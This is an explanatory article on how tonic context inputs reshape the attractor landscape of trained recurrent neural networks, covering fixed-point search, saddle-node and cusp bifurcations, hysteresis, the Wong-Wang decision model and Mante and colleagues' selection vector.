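# How context and input signals change the attractor landscape of a trained recurrent network

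## What a constant input does to a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network consists of simple units that feed their outputs back into one another, so its activity depends on its own recent activity as well as on outside input. Neuroscientists train these networks on laboratory tasks as models of how populations of neurons might compute. Training sets the connection strengths, which then stay fixed, but the network can still respond differently to the same stimulus depending on a further input, the context cue, which indicates which task applies. For example, it can respond in the direction of the stimulus under one cue and in the opposite direction under another. The cue is usually a tonic input, meaning one that stays constant for much longer than the network takes to respond.

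A common explanation uses dynamical systems theory. A network's activity tends to drift toward certain resting patterns, and a constant input can change where those patterns lie, how many there are, and which starting points lead to each one.

### The network equation

The state of a network is the list of all its unit activities at one moment. For N units it is a point h in a space with N axes. The list matters because, together with the present input, it fixes what happens next, with no need for the earlier history, as Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, put it in their survey of neural computation. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, use a standard equation for how the state changes, which without its noise term reads

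τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W h + B u + b).

Here W holds the recurrent weights (unit to unit), B the input weights, u the inputs, and b the bias, a constant offset for each unit. The nonlinearity σ acts on each unit separately. It may be tanh, which flattens out at −1 and +1, or softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which never goes below zero. The time constant τ sets the pace: without the σ term, activity would decay to zero at a rate of 1/τ. On a computer the same network advances in steps,

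h(t+1) = (1 − γ) h(t) + γ σ(W h(t) + B u + b),

where γ is the step length divided by τ. Driscoll and colleagues set it to 0.2.

When u is constant, B u and b are both fixed lists of N numbers, and the equation contains only their sum, so a network with bias b and constant input u behaves exactly like a network with no input and bias b + B u. Each value of the input defines its own frozen-input system, whose rule of motion does not depend on time. The networks of Driscoll and colleagues have 20 inputs, 15 of which are task cues that are switched on one at a time. Switching on a cue only adds that cue's column of B to the bias and leaves the recurrent weights unchanged.

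The effect of an added constant depends on those weights. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses the same equivalence between biases and static inputs for large random networks with gates (units that control how fast other units update or how strongly those units feed back). Depending on the network's settings, a static input either turned chaotic activity into a steady state or made a stable network chaotic.

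### Fixed points, basins and boundaries

Let F(h, u) be the velocity of the state, which is the right-hand side of the equation divided by τ. A fixed point is a state p with F(p, u) = 0, so the frozen-input system stays at p once it gets there. The step-by-step version has the same fixed points as the continuous one, as *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) points out, because both require p = σ(W p + B u + b).

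Whether nearby states return to p depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at p. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i's velocity per small change in unit j. For this network it is

J = (−I + D W)/τ,

with I the identity matrix and D a diagonal matrix of gains, the slopes of σ at each unit's present operating point. The input u does not appear in J directly. It can alter stability only by moving units to steeper or flatter parts of σ, and a tanh unit driven far from zero has a gain close to nothing.

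In continuous time, p is stable if every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part. In discrete time, p is stable if every eigenvalue of the update rule's Jacobian has an absolute value (modulus) below one. If ν is an eigenvalue of D W, these conditions become Re ν < 1 and |1 − γ + γν| < 1. The discrete condition is stricter. For example, when γ = 0.2, a real ν must lie between −9 and 1. Driscoll and colleagues state the discrete test loosely, as a real part below one. The pair 0.9 ± 0.6i would pass that test, but its modulus is about 1.08, so it describes a growing oscillation.

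A small example from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, shows the main cases:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂.

The fixed points are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Both eigenvalues equal −1 at the outer two, so those points are attractors. At the origin the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle, which states approach along one direction and leave along another. The set of states that end at an attractor is its basin, and the boundary between two basins is the separatrix. Here the separatrix is the curve of states that flow into the saddle, and it passes through the origin with a slope of about −1.37. In a network of N units, a saddle with one unstable direction has N − 1 stable ones, so the states that flow into it form an (N − 1)-dimensional surface that can separate two basins.

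All these terms are defined for one value of the input at a time. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) defines fixed points, basins and multistability "in u", where u is the input. The same state can belong to different basins under different inputs. The attractor landscape is the arrangement of attractors, unstable points and basin boundaries for one input. "Landscape" is only a metaphor, since most trained networks have no energy function that decreases as the state changes.

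Trained networks also use slow points, which are states with a very small but nonzero velocity. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two input pulses and found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. They ran the network for 1,000 seconds from the slow points to see the drift along the sheet. A trial lasted only about 30 seconds, so the sheet effectively acted as a surface of fixed points during the task. A line attractor is the one-dimensional version, a line of stable or nearly stable states that can hold a continuous value such as accumulated evidence. A ring attractor is a closed loop of such states and can hold an angle. Nearby states return to the ring but hardly move along it.

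Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object to taking names like "ring attractor" literally, because almost any small change to the weights destroys an exact continuum of fixed points. In a 256-unit memory network with a supposed ring attractor, they found an attracting closed curve with two fixed points, along which the network's state moves slowly from the unstable point to the stable one. The two descriptions predict much the same memory over a short delay, but on the curve they found, every remembered angle would drift toward the same value if the delay were long enough.

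### Three effects of an input

An input can change what a network does in three ways, and the behaviour alone does not show which of them took place.

A brief pulse can move the state from one attractor to another without changing the landscape. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a one-bit memory that has to hold the sign of the last pulse. Two attractors store the two signs, and a large enough pulse carries the state over the saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak had already tested the idea on a trained network of 1,000 units that stored three bits. With the input off, they found 26 fixed points: eight attractors (one for each memory), 16 saddles with one unstable direction, and two points with four unstable directions and no obvious use. As they increased the size of one pulse from zero to its normal value in small steps,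 the trajectories passed closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the new memory. Strictly, a pulse also defines another frozen-input system while it lasts, but it ends before the state can settle there, so its only lasting effect is to move the state.

A tonic input can also deform the landscape while every fixed point survives with its stability unchanged. This is enough to reverse a decision. Take a single variable with

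dx/dt = (1 − x²)(x − s),

and let the input set s somewhere between −1 and 1. There are always two attractors, at −1 and +1, and one unstable point at s. A state that starts at zero goes to +1 if s = −0.1 and to −1 if s = +0.1. Nothing has appeared or vanished. The boundary has moved from one side of the starting state to the other.

Driscoll and colleagues observed this in a network of 256 units trained to respond either toward a remembered stimulus or away from it. They mixed the two task cues in varying proportions while the stimulus was on. At every mixture they found two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them, and the unstable one moved smoothly as the mixture changed. The state ended at a different stable point in each task. Marraffa and colleagues report a similar result in a 100-unit network that judges the sign of one of two streams of evidence. Whenever evidence was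 present, the network had two stable points, and the value of the evidence set the position of the unstable point between them. At one value, the input directly pushed the state toward the wrong choice, but the state still reached the correct one because it had started in the basin of the correct choice. But the number of fixed points in this network must change somewhere around zero evidence, because with no evidence they found a stable point near the starting states, and the unstable point for positive evidence is a different one from that for negative evidence.

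The third possibility is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of the fixed points (or of other attractors) as the input passes a critical value. In the most common kind, the saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable fixed point meet and vanish, or appear together. When the input is just past the value where they vanish, the state still slows down near where they used to be, at a slow point that Sussillo and Barak call a ghost.

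Unlike a deformation, a bifurcation can dislodge a state that has already settled. In the one-variable example, moving s from −0.1 to +0.1 changes where a state at zero goes but does nothing to a state resting at +1. That state would leave only if its attractor lost stability or disappeared. A cue that deforms the landscape can therefore influence a decision the network has not yet made, but removing an attractor can erase a memory it is already holding.

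A network's behaviour can change without a bifurcation. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, discuss an example from Doya, a single unit with a recurrent weight of 5 and an adjustable bias. Bifurcations occur at only two values of the bias. Between those values, two attractors coexist, and a small change of bias can move the boundary between their basins past the state. Conversely, if a bifurcation creates or destroys some other attractor while the state is in an unaffected basin, the state carries on as before.

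### Bifurcations in use and in training

Much of the literature on bifurcations in recurrent networks concerns changes in the weights during training rather than changes in input. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) describes training the recurrent weights as shaping the landscape, possibly through bifurcations. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) proved for a class of piecewise-linear networks that some bifurcations drive the training gradient to infinity and others drive it to zero. They also found sudden jumps in the training error at bifurcations. Heim and Avery (2019), in *Adaptive anomaly detection in chaotic time series*, avoid these problems by leaving the recurrent weights random and training only the output.

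A constant input acts as a bias, which is a parameter, so the same mathematics describes bifurcations caused by training and by inputs. However, a training step changes the frozen-input systems for many inputs at once, and the change persists. A cue selects one system from a family that training has already fixed. It does so within a trial, while the network's state carries over from the moment before, and removing the cue restores the earlier landscape. Context-dependent computation in a trained network involves bifurcations caused by inputs while the weights stay fixed.

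### Finding fixed points and following them

Nobody can solve p = σ(W p + B u + b) by hand for hundreds of units. Running the network forward finds its attractors, and running it backward finds points that are unstable in every direction, but neither finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak's answer was to turn the search into a minimisation. They define

q(h) = ½ |F(h, u)|²,

half the squared speed of the state, and let a standard optimiser reduce q from many starting states. It reaches zero only at fixed points, whatever their stability. Where the optimiser stops at a small positive value it has found a slow point, and such a minimum normally requires the Jacobian to have an eigenvalue of zero. The starting states usually come from the network's own activity during the task, so the search covers the regions that matter for behaviour.

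A search for fixed points has to use the right input value. Sussillo and Barak left the input out when they analyzed their three-bit memory network, because its input pulses are short and they wanted to know where the state rests between pulses. They included the input for a network that produces sine waves at a frequency set by a static input, and the fixed points they found did not exist without it.

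The method is still in use. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) ran it from six starting states for each of two rhythms and accepted a point when q fell below 10⁻¹⁰. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started it from 10,000 states that networks had visited while reading text. Driscoll and colleagues kept points with q from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁵. Values of q are not strictly comparable across studies, partly because some authors drop the factor of one half and some measure movement per step instead of per unit of time. But the range in Driscoll and colleagues' study alone spans twelve orders of magnitude, so deciding what counts as a fixed point involves considerable judgement. Marraffa and colleagues criticise such thresholds as subjective.

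A search from finitely many starts can also miss fixed points, and Eisenmann and colleagues add that numerical searches scale poorly to large networks and are not designed to find repeating cycles. Their own algorithm locates fixed points and cycles exactly, but only in piecewise-linear networks. Fixed points also leave most of the separatrix unmapped, because q is zero at the saddle but not along the rest of the boundary. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) therefore trains a second network to locate it. The linear approximation is guaranteed only at hyperbolic points, which have no eigenvalue exactly on the border between stable and unstable. Bifurcation points and ideal line attractors are not hyperbolic. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) describes the problem as having done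 little harm in practice.

To learn what an input does, one has to connect the fixed points at one input value with those at another. Calculus gives the local answer. As long as J has no zero eigenvalue, a small change in u moves the fixed point smoothly, at the rate

dp/du = (I − D W)⁻¹ D B.

Continuation methods track a fixed point by changing the input slightly, searching again from the old fixed point, and repeating. When an eigenvalue of the Jacobian reaches zero, the Jacobian is no longer invertible, and the fixed point may vanish or split. A complex pair of eigenvalues can also cross the imaginary axis, in which case the point persists but its stability changes. A cruder method repeats the full search at each parameter value. *Attractor metadynamics in terms of target points in slow-fast systems* (2016) uses this method on a network with slowly changing biases, freezing them at successive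 moments and minimising q from random starts each time.

Driscoll and colleagues apply the cruder procedure to pairs of real inputs and call it input interpolation. They mix the two inputs as (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂, raise α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and search for fixed points at each step. There may be hundreds, so they usually follow only one. To choose it, they run the network under each mixed input and take the fixed point closest to the network's state at the end of the task period. They then record how far this point moves between steps and how its largest eigenvalue changes. If the point moves smoothly and its stability doesn't change, they conclude that the two inputs share it. If it jumps, or an eigenvalue crosses the stability boundary, they infer a bifurcation.

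If a fixed point moves smoothly as one input is gradually changed into another, that is good evidence that the fixed points at the two inputs correspond, especially because the network never received the intermediate inputs in training. A jump is harder to interpret. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that another path between the same two inputs might avoid the bifurcation, and nobody can check every path through a space of 20 inputs. The nearest fixed point can also jump without a bifurcation. If the boundary between two basins moves past the starting state, the trajectory ends at a different attractor, even though both attractors were there all along. Distinguishing this case from a bifurcation requires finding all the fixed points at each step.

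### How long the input has to stay constant

All of this assumes that the input stays constant long enough for the state to respond to the frozen-input system. That is plausible in the laboratory-style tasks. In those used by Driscoll and colleagues, the inputs change only between task periods, apart from noise, and most periods last between 200 and 1,600 milliseconds.

How long an input must stay constant for the network to settle depends on the slowest eigenvalue near the fixed point, so the time constant τ is a poor guide. In the step-by-step network with γ = 0.2, an eigenvalue of 0.99 means that a disturbance takes about 100 steps, or 20 time constants, to shrink to a third of its size. Close to a saddle-node bifurcation, that eigenvalue approaches one and the response time grows without limit. The assumption that the network has time to settle is therefore weakest at the input values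 where the landscape is about to change. A network that reads text receives a new input at every word, but *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) still begins with the fixed points for a constant input, and then studies how the incoming words alter the motion around them. When the input keeps changing, even the separatrix moves from step to step, as *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) shows for a network driven by a random sequence.

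## One and two units: bifurcations that can be computed by hand

Take a single unit that feeds its output back to itself:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(w x + b).

Here x is the unit's activity, w is the weight of its connection to itself, and b is the sum of its bias and any constant input. Time is in units of the time constant τ.

A fixed point satisfies x = tanh(w x + b). No simple formula gives x for a chosen b, but the reverse is easy:

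b = artanh(x) − w x,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. One can pick any resting activity between −1 and 1 and read off the input that produces it. Stability is also easy to check. The slope of tanh at a fixed point is 1 − x², so a small disturbance grows or shrinks at the rate −1 + w(1 − x²). The product w(1 − x²) is the loop gain, the fraction of a small change in x that comes back through the unit's own connection. The fixed point is stable if the loop gain is below one.

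For w = 2, the fixed points are:

| Input b | Lower stable point | Unstable point | Upper stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 | 0 | 0.958 |
| 0.3 | −0.908 | −0.311 | 0.978 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | −0.585 | 0.986 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 0.989 |

Without input, a state at −0.2 falls to −0.958. With b = 0.3 it rises to 0.978, because the unstable point has moved from 0 to −0.311 and now lies below the state. All three fixed points remain, with the same stability. The input only has to last long enough to carry the state past zero, which takes about 1.1 time constants. The state then continues to 0.958 even if the input is removed. If the input ends sooner, the state falls back to −0.958.

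### The critical input

As b increases, the lower stable point and the unstable point move toward each other, and somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6 they disappear. The formula for b shows where. For w greater than one, the curve artanh(x) − w x has a peak at a negative value of x, and an input higher than the peak has no fixed point on that side. At the peak the slope of the curve is zero:

1/(1 − x²) − w = 0, so x = −√(1 − 1/w).

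Substituting this x gives the critical input,

b_c = w √(1 − 1/w) − artanh √(1 − 1/w).

For w = 2 the two points meet at x = −0.707, and b_c = 1.414 − 0.881 = 0.533. Above this input the unit has only one attractor, near 0.987. The unit is symmetric, so the upper attractor disappears in the same way when b falls below −0.533.

This is a saddle-node bifurcation, named for networks with two or more units, where the unstable fixed point of the pair is usually a saddle. The peak occurs where the loop gain, w(1 − x²), equals one, so a small disturbance neither grows nor shrinks. At this point, an eigenvalue of the Jacobian is zero.

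Two warning signs precede the bifurcation. The gap between the two points shrinks in proportion to the square root of b_c − b, so it closes fastest just before the bifurcation. The lower attractor also gets weaker. A small disturbance decays at a rate of 0.83 per time constant at b = 0, but only 0.29 at b = 0.5.

The same condition implies that, with w = 2, no constant input can make the unit settle between −0.707 and 0.707, because every fixed point in that range is unstable. Eisenmann and colleagues credit Doya with first pointing out that, because behaviour jumps across a saddle-node bifurcation, training may be unable to reach a target output even in principle.

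### The cusp

The critical input is 0.208 for w = 1.5, 0.533 for w = 2 and 1.303 for w = 3. For w of one or less, artanh(x) − w x rises steadily with x, so each input gives exactly one fixed point and no constant input can cause a bifurcation.

In the (w, b) plane, the curves b = b_c and b = −b_c both start at the point (1, 0) and spread apart as w grows. The unit has three fixed points between the curves and one outside them. Near (1, 0), b_c is roughly ⅔(w − 1)^(3/2), so the curves leave that point in the same direction and the region between them narrows to a sharp tip, called a cusp.

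A cusp allows a network to move from one attractor to the other without a jump. Starting at the lower attractor, one can reduce w below one, raise b, and then increase w again. The fixed point moves smoothly and becomes the upper attractor, whereas raising b alone at w = 2 would have destroyed it. Driscoll and colleagues' caveat about input interpolation is based on the same possibility. In larger networks, a context input can lower the gain of some units, which has much the same effect as reducing w.

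If b stays at zero while w increases past one, the single fixed point at zero becomes unstable and two stable ones appear on either side. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, and it depends on the symmetry of the unit. With any other value of b, one attractor continues smoothly and the other appears separately, through a saddle-node bifurcation. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, classifies bifurcations by their codimension, roughly the number of parameters that must take particular values for the bifurcation to occur. A saddle-node bifurcation has codimension one, so changing a single input will often cause one. A cusp has codimension two, so an input that varies along a line would reach it only by coincidence. Beer points out that symmetry can lower the codimension, which makes pitchforks common in symmetrical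 models.

Beer also gives closed formulas for a unit with a logistic response, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and finds its cusp at a weight of 4 and an input of −2. This corresponds to the tanh unit's cusp at (1, 0), because a tanh unit with weight w and input b behaves exactly like a logistic unit with weight 4w and input 2b − 2w. For w = 2, the equivalent logistic weight is 8, and Beer's formula puts the two saddle-node bifurcations at inputs of about −5.07 and −2.93. The conversion gives the same values, since it maps the tanh unit's bifurcations at b = ±0.533 to −4 ± 1.066.

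### Hysteresis when the input is withdrawn

Suppose the unit with w = 2 rests at −0.958 and b increases slowly from zero. Its activity rises gradually to −0.707, then jumps to about 0.987 when b passes 0.533. If b then returns to zero, the activity drops only slightly, to 0.958. It falls to the lower attractor only when b goes below −0.533. For inputs between −0.533 and 0.533, the activity therefore depends on the input's past values as well as its present one. This hysteresis lets the unit store one bit.

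An input of 0.3 has no such effect on a state that has already settled at −0.958. The state moves to −0.908 while the input is on, then returns to −0.958 afterward because it never leaves its original basin.

### Bifurcation surfaces in input space

With two units, a constant input is a pair of numbers, and saddle-node bifurcations occur along curves in the plane of possible inputs. With three units, they occur on surfaces in a three-dimensional space. Beer (1995), in *On the Dynamics of Small Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied small networks using elementary analysis and numerical work, partly because researchers were using them as model nervous systems for autonomous agents. Haschke and Steil (2004), in *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs*, describe earlier studies of these boundaries, including Beer's, as purely numerical and often limited to simplified weights.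 They found a way to write down the boundaries for any weight matrix. Their paper builds on Haschke's thesis, *Bifurcations in discrete-time neural networks* (2003), and a journal version followed, *Input space bifurcation manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (Steil and Haschke, 2005).

Haschke and Steil hold the weights fixed and treat the inputs as the parameters. At each step, their network updates its state x to tanh(W x + u), where u is the vector of inputs. Solving for the fixed points and the bifurcation condition together is difficult, so they separate the two problems.

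They first look only at the gains, ψᵢ = 1 − xᵢ², which lie between zero and one. A saddle-node bifurcation requires det(D W − I) = 0, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains. For two units this becomes

1 − w₁₁ψ₁ − w₂₂ψ₂ + ψ₁ψ₂ det W = 0,

and for each value of ψ₁ it has at most one solution for ψ₂, except in special cases. They then work back from gains to inputs. Each gain corresponds to two possible activities, xᵢ = +√(1 − ψᵢ) and xᵢ = −√(1 − ψᵢ), and each combination of activities gives exactly one input,

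u = artanh(x) − W x.

Repeating this for many values of ψ₁ traces the curve. With one unit, the first step gives ψ = 1/w and the second gives the critical input derived above.

Beer's 2021 paper applies the method to continuous-time networks with logistic units, whose gains lie between zero and ¼. One example has recurrent weights of 10 and −10 onto the first unit, and 10 and 2 onto the second. The gains 0.15 and 1/32 satisfy the saddle-node condition. Working back from them gives four pairs of inputs, approximately (3.01, −6.70), (−6.35, −11.63), (6.35, −0.37) and (−3.01, −5.30). At each pair, a small input change in the right direction removes a stable point and a saddle.

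Some bifurcations on the curve leave all the attractors in place. The gains 0.2 and 1/22 also satisfy the condition, but the second eigenvalue there is positive, at about 0.09, so the two points that meet are a saddle and a point that is unstable in every direction.

Two units can also oscillate. In a Hopf bifurcation, a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses the stability boundary, and a repeating cycle normally appears or vanishes. In Beer's example this happens along part of the line 10ψ₁ + 2ψ₂ = 2, so a constant input can start or stop a rhythm. Haschke and Steil used the equivalent bifurcation in discrete time to build an oscillator from three units. Two of them produce a rhythm when their inputs lie inside a closed region of the input plane, and they drive a third unit with strong self-excitation. The third unit's input controls the size of its oscillation, while the first two units set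 the frequency. The third unit keeps its hysteresis, so raising and lowering its input can switch it between two stable rhythms.

The method quickly becomes impractical as units are added. Each unit doubles the number of ways to convert gains back to inputs, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ branches, which is more than a million for 20 units. Haschke and Steil consider a full picture unfeasible beyond three units. Large networks usually have few input channels, so one could examine only the part of input space those channels reach, but Haschke and Steil warn that even this part is complicated because the bifurcation condition involves every unit. The formulas also cover only local bifurcations of fixed points. Other methods are needed for bifurcations of cycles and for global bifurcations, in which the curves leaving a saddle connect differently.

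*Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* describes small networks designed with bifurcation analysis to remember any number of bits. For trained networks driven by changing inputs, the paper found that bifurcation analysis alone was not enough, and introduced an algorithm that extracts the attractors, and the switches between them, from the network's activity during the task.

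### Competition between two units

In a simple model of a decision, each of two units excites itself and inhibits the other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + tanh(x₁ − x₂ + u₁),
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + tanh(x₂ − x₁ + u₂).

In the first case, both units receive the same input u, and one fixed point always has x₁ = x₂ = tanh(u). A small difference between the units grows if 2(1 − x²) is above one at that point and shrinks if it is below one. At u = −0.93 both units rest at −0.73, where 2(1 − x²) is 0.93, so this state is stable. There are also two stable states in which one unit is at 0.52 and the other at −0.98. Two saddles separate them from the resting state, so there are five fixed points in total, three of which are attractors.

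Raising the common input to zero moves the symmetrical state to (0, 0), where tanh is steepest and the product is 2. The state became a saddle on the way, at u = −0.881, when the two old saddles merged with it. The remaining attractors are (0.958, −0.958) and (−0.958, 0.958), so even a tiny difference between the units grows until one wins. If the common input then returns to −0.93, the winning unit settles at 0.52 and the network retains the decision.

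An unequal input acts differently. Set u₁ = s and u₂ = −s. The sum x₁ + x₂ now decays to zero, while half the difference, y = (x₁ − x₂)/2, obeys

dy/dt = −y + tanh(2y + s).

This is the one-unit network with w = 2 and b = s. The separatrix is the straight line through the saddle along which x₁ − x₂ is constant. At s = 0 it is the line x₁ = x₂. At s = 0.3 it is the line x₁ − x₂ = −0.622, so a state with equal initial activities is well inside the first unit's basin. At s = 0.533 the saddle meets the second unit's attractor and both vanish, so for larger s the first unit wins from any starting state.

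### The decision model of Wong and Wang

Wong and Wang (2006), in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, used a similar competition to explain recordings from monkeys that had to judge which of two directions a field of dots was moving in. Activity in the lateral intraparietal cortex ramped up over hundreds of milliseconds before a decision, and the ramping correlated with reaction time. Wong and Wang simplified a detailed model with spiking neurons to two variables, s₁ and s₂, one for each population. The variables represent slow synaptic activation, mainly through NMDA receptors, and each follows

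ds/dt = −s/τ + (1 − s) γ r,

where r is the population's firing rate and γ is a constant. The firing rate depends on the total input current I:

r = (aI − b)/(1 − exp(−d(aI − b))),

with a, b and d constants. It is close to zero for weak currents and rises almost in a straight line for strong ones. The currents are

I₁ = J_E s₁ + J_I s₂ + I_b + J_ext μ(1 + c),
I₂ = J_E s₂ + J_I s₁ + I_b + J_ext μ(1 − c).

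J_E is the positive self-excitation, J_I is the negative inhibition between the populations, and I_b is a constant background current. The strength μ is the same for both populations. The coherence c, which is how much the dots move together, makes their inputs unequal.

With no stimulus (μ = 0), the model has five steady states, three of them stable. *Analysis of a Decision-making Model*, a tutorial for the brain-simulation package BrainPy, reproduces this result. In one stable state both populations are nearly silent, and in each of the other two, one population is active. When a strong enough stimulus reaches both populations equally, the resting state stops being an attractor, leaving two decision attractors with a saddle between them. The stimulus moves both populations to a steeper part of their response curves, where feedback amplifies small differences between them. When the stimulus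 ends, the resting state becomes stable again, but the network can stay in the decision attractor it has reached and so retain the choice.

Unequal input moves the saddle, and with it the separatrix, toward the attractor for the weaker side. The resting state where a trial starts then lies inside the basin for the stronger side. At low coherence the separatrix passes close to this starting state, and random fluctuations can carry the network across it to the wrong choice. At high enough coherence the saddle and the attractor for the weaker side annihilate each other, and one outcome remains. In the full model the separatrix is curved, because the sum and difference of the two variables do not decouple as they do in the tanh example. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) deals with such boundaries in larger, piecewise-linear networks.

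The saddle also affects how long a decision takes. A state that starts near the separatrix moves toward the saddle, slows down near it, and then leaves along the unstable direction. Higher coherence puts the start farther from the separatrix, so the state spends less time near the saddle and the decision is faster. According to *Dynamics of Multiple-Choice Decision Making* (2022), analysis of the two-variable model showed that the local dynamics of the saddle explain how reaction time depends on coherence. The paper suggests that a similar structure may underlie choices among more than two options, where decisions are slower and less often correct.

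Wong and Wang chose this model's connections by hand and derived its equations from a biophysical model, without training it on the task. The model shows that a common input can create the conditions for a decision and that an unequal input can bias the decision, but it cannot show whether training would lead a network to the same solution.

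## A network trained to integrate one of two evidence streams

The decision models in the previous section receive evidence about only one question. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, used a task in which one display contains evidence about two questions and a cue determines which to answer. They trained two macaque monkeys to watch a field of moving red and green dots for 0.75 seconds. The monkeys had to report whether the dots moved mostly left or right in the motion context, and whether more dots were red or green in the colour context. The shape and colour of a point on the screen indicated the context, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of each kind of evidence varied at random from trial to trial, so motion and colour often favoured different targets.

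The monkeys largely ignored the irrelevant evidence. A long-standing explanation is that the brain filters it out before it reaches the areas that form a decision. Mante and colleagues argued against this because irrelevant motion still produced strong responses in the prefrontal cortex. However, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani later fitted prefrontal recordings equally well with a model in which context subtly changes the inputs (*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, 2024). Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task to look for a mechanism that needs no filter.

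### The network and its training

In the form that Marraffa and colleagues use, the network's equation is

τ dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + B u,

plus noise. Here x holds the summed input of each unit, and tanh(x) is the unit's output. Because tanh now acts before the recurrent weights, the Jacobian is (−I + W D)/τ instead of (−I + D W)/τ, with D again the diagonal matrix of gains. In this form, a given input always pushes x in the same direction, along that input's column of B, whatever the context.

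The input u has four entries. Two carry the motion and colour evidence and can be positive or negative. The other two encode the context as (1, 0) under one cue and (0, 1) under the other. Every unit receives all four entries, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the unit outputs.

Mante and colleagues started the network from random weights and specified only its output at the end of the stimulus, which should be +1 if the relevant evidence favoured one choice and −1 if it favoured the other. At each time step, the evidence was a random number drawn around a mean that stayed the same throughout the trial. A single sample was unreliable, so the network could do better by adding samples up.

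They then simulated 14,400 trials, with mean evidence strengths of 0.03, 0.12 and 0.50 in either direction. The irrelevant evidence had no effect on the output, which was essentially a running total of the relevant evidence up to a limit. But the cue changes neither W nor B, so both streams enter the network at full strength in both contexts, and the recurrent dynamics have to discard the irrelevant one.

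### Two lines of slow points

Mante and colleagues searched for fixed points separately in the motion and colour contexts, with the context cue on and the sensory inputs off. In each context they found many fixed points, arranged roughly in a line. Each line exists only under its own cue, and the two lines occupy different parts of state space. At each fixed point on a line, one eigenvalue is close to zero and the rest have strongly negative real parts, so a disturbance dies out quickly unless it points along the line. Each line has an ordinary attractor at either end, one with an output of +1 and the other with an output of −1.

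The state's position along the line stores the running total of the evidence. While the evidence is on, the state moves parallel to the line, at a distance proportional to the average strength of the evidence. When the evidence stops, the state returns to the line.

The line of fixed points explains how the network accumulates evidence, but not how it selects which evidence to accumulate. Mante and colleagues placed the network at one of the fixed points, gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour input, and followed the state afterward. A motion pulse pushed the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. The state then moved farther in the same direction in the motion context, but moved back and cancelled the push in the colour context. Colour pulses had the opposite pattern. The linear approximation around each fixed point reproduced these paths well, so the Jacobian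 can be used to explain the selection.

### The selection vector

Let δ be a small displacement from one of these fixed points and b the column of B for one evidence stream, whose value at time t is s(t). Then

dδ/dt = J δ + b s(t)/τ.

The line runs along the right eigenvector r, which satisfies J r = λ r with λ close to zero. The same eigenvalue has a left eigenvector l, which satisfies lᵀJ = λ lᵀ. Multiplying the equation by lᵀ gives

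d(l·δ)/dt = λ (l·δ) + (l·b) s(t)/τ.

If λ is small enough to neglect over a trial, l·δ changes only when evidence arrives, by an amount that depends on l·b. Every other component of δ decays. If l is scaled so that l·r = 1, the state ends up on the line at a distance l·δ from where it started, in units of r.

Mante and colleagues call l the selection vector. After a pulse, l·δ stays constant, so the state relaxes along a path at right angles to l. An input's lasting effect is l·b. Its immediate push along the line depends on r·b and is a poor predictor of the lasting effect. A trained network's J generally isn't symmetric. If it were, l and r would point in the same direction and the two measures would agree.

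The cue can turn the selection vector l because it moves units to steeper or flatter parts of tanh, which changes D. In the trained network, l turned between contexts, while the line of fixed points kept nearly the same direction. Under each cue, l at every fixed point was aligned with the relevant input and orthogonal to the irrelevant one.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose x is the position along the line and y is the displacement away from it. Let a motion pulse push the state by (1, 1) and a colour pulse push it by (1, −1). Both move it one unit along the line. In the motion context, let

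dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −y,

and in the colour context, let

dx/dt = −y,  dy/dt = −y.

In both contexts, the states with y = 0 form a line of fixed points along (1, 0), and the eigenvalues are 0 and −1. Only the sign of the coupling from y to x differs, so the left eigenvector for eigenvalue zero is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context.

| Pulse | State just after the pulse | Final state, motion context | Final state, colour context |
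|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

The final value of x is the dot product of the pulse and the selection vector. For the motion pulse, it is 1 + 1 = 2 in the motion context and 1 − 1 = 0 in the colour context. As y decays from 1 to 0, it moves x by one unit, forward in the motion context and backward in the colour context.

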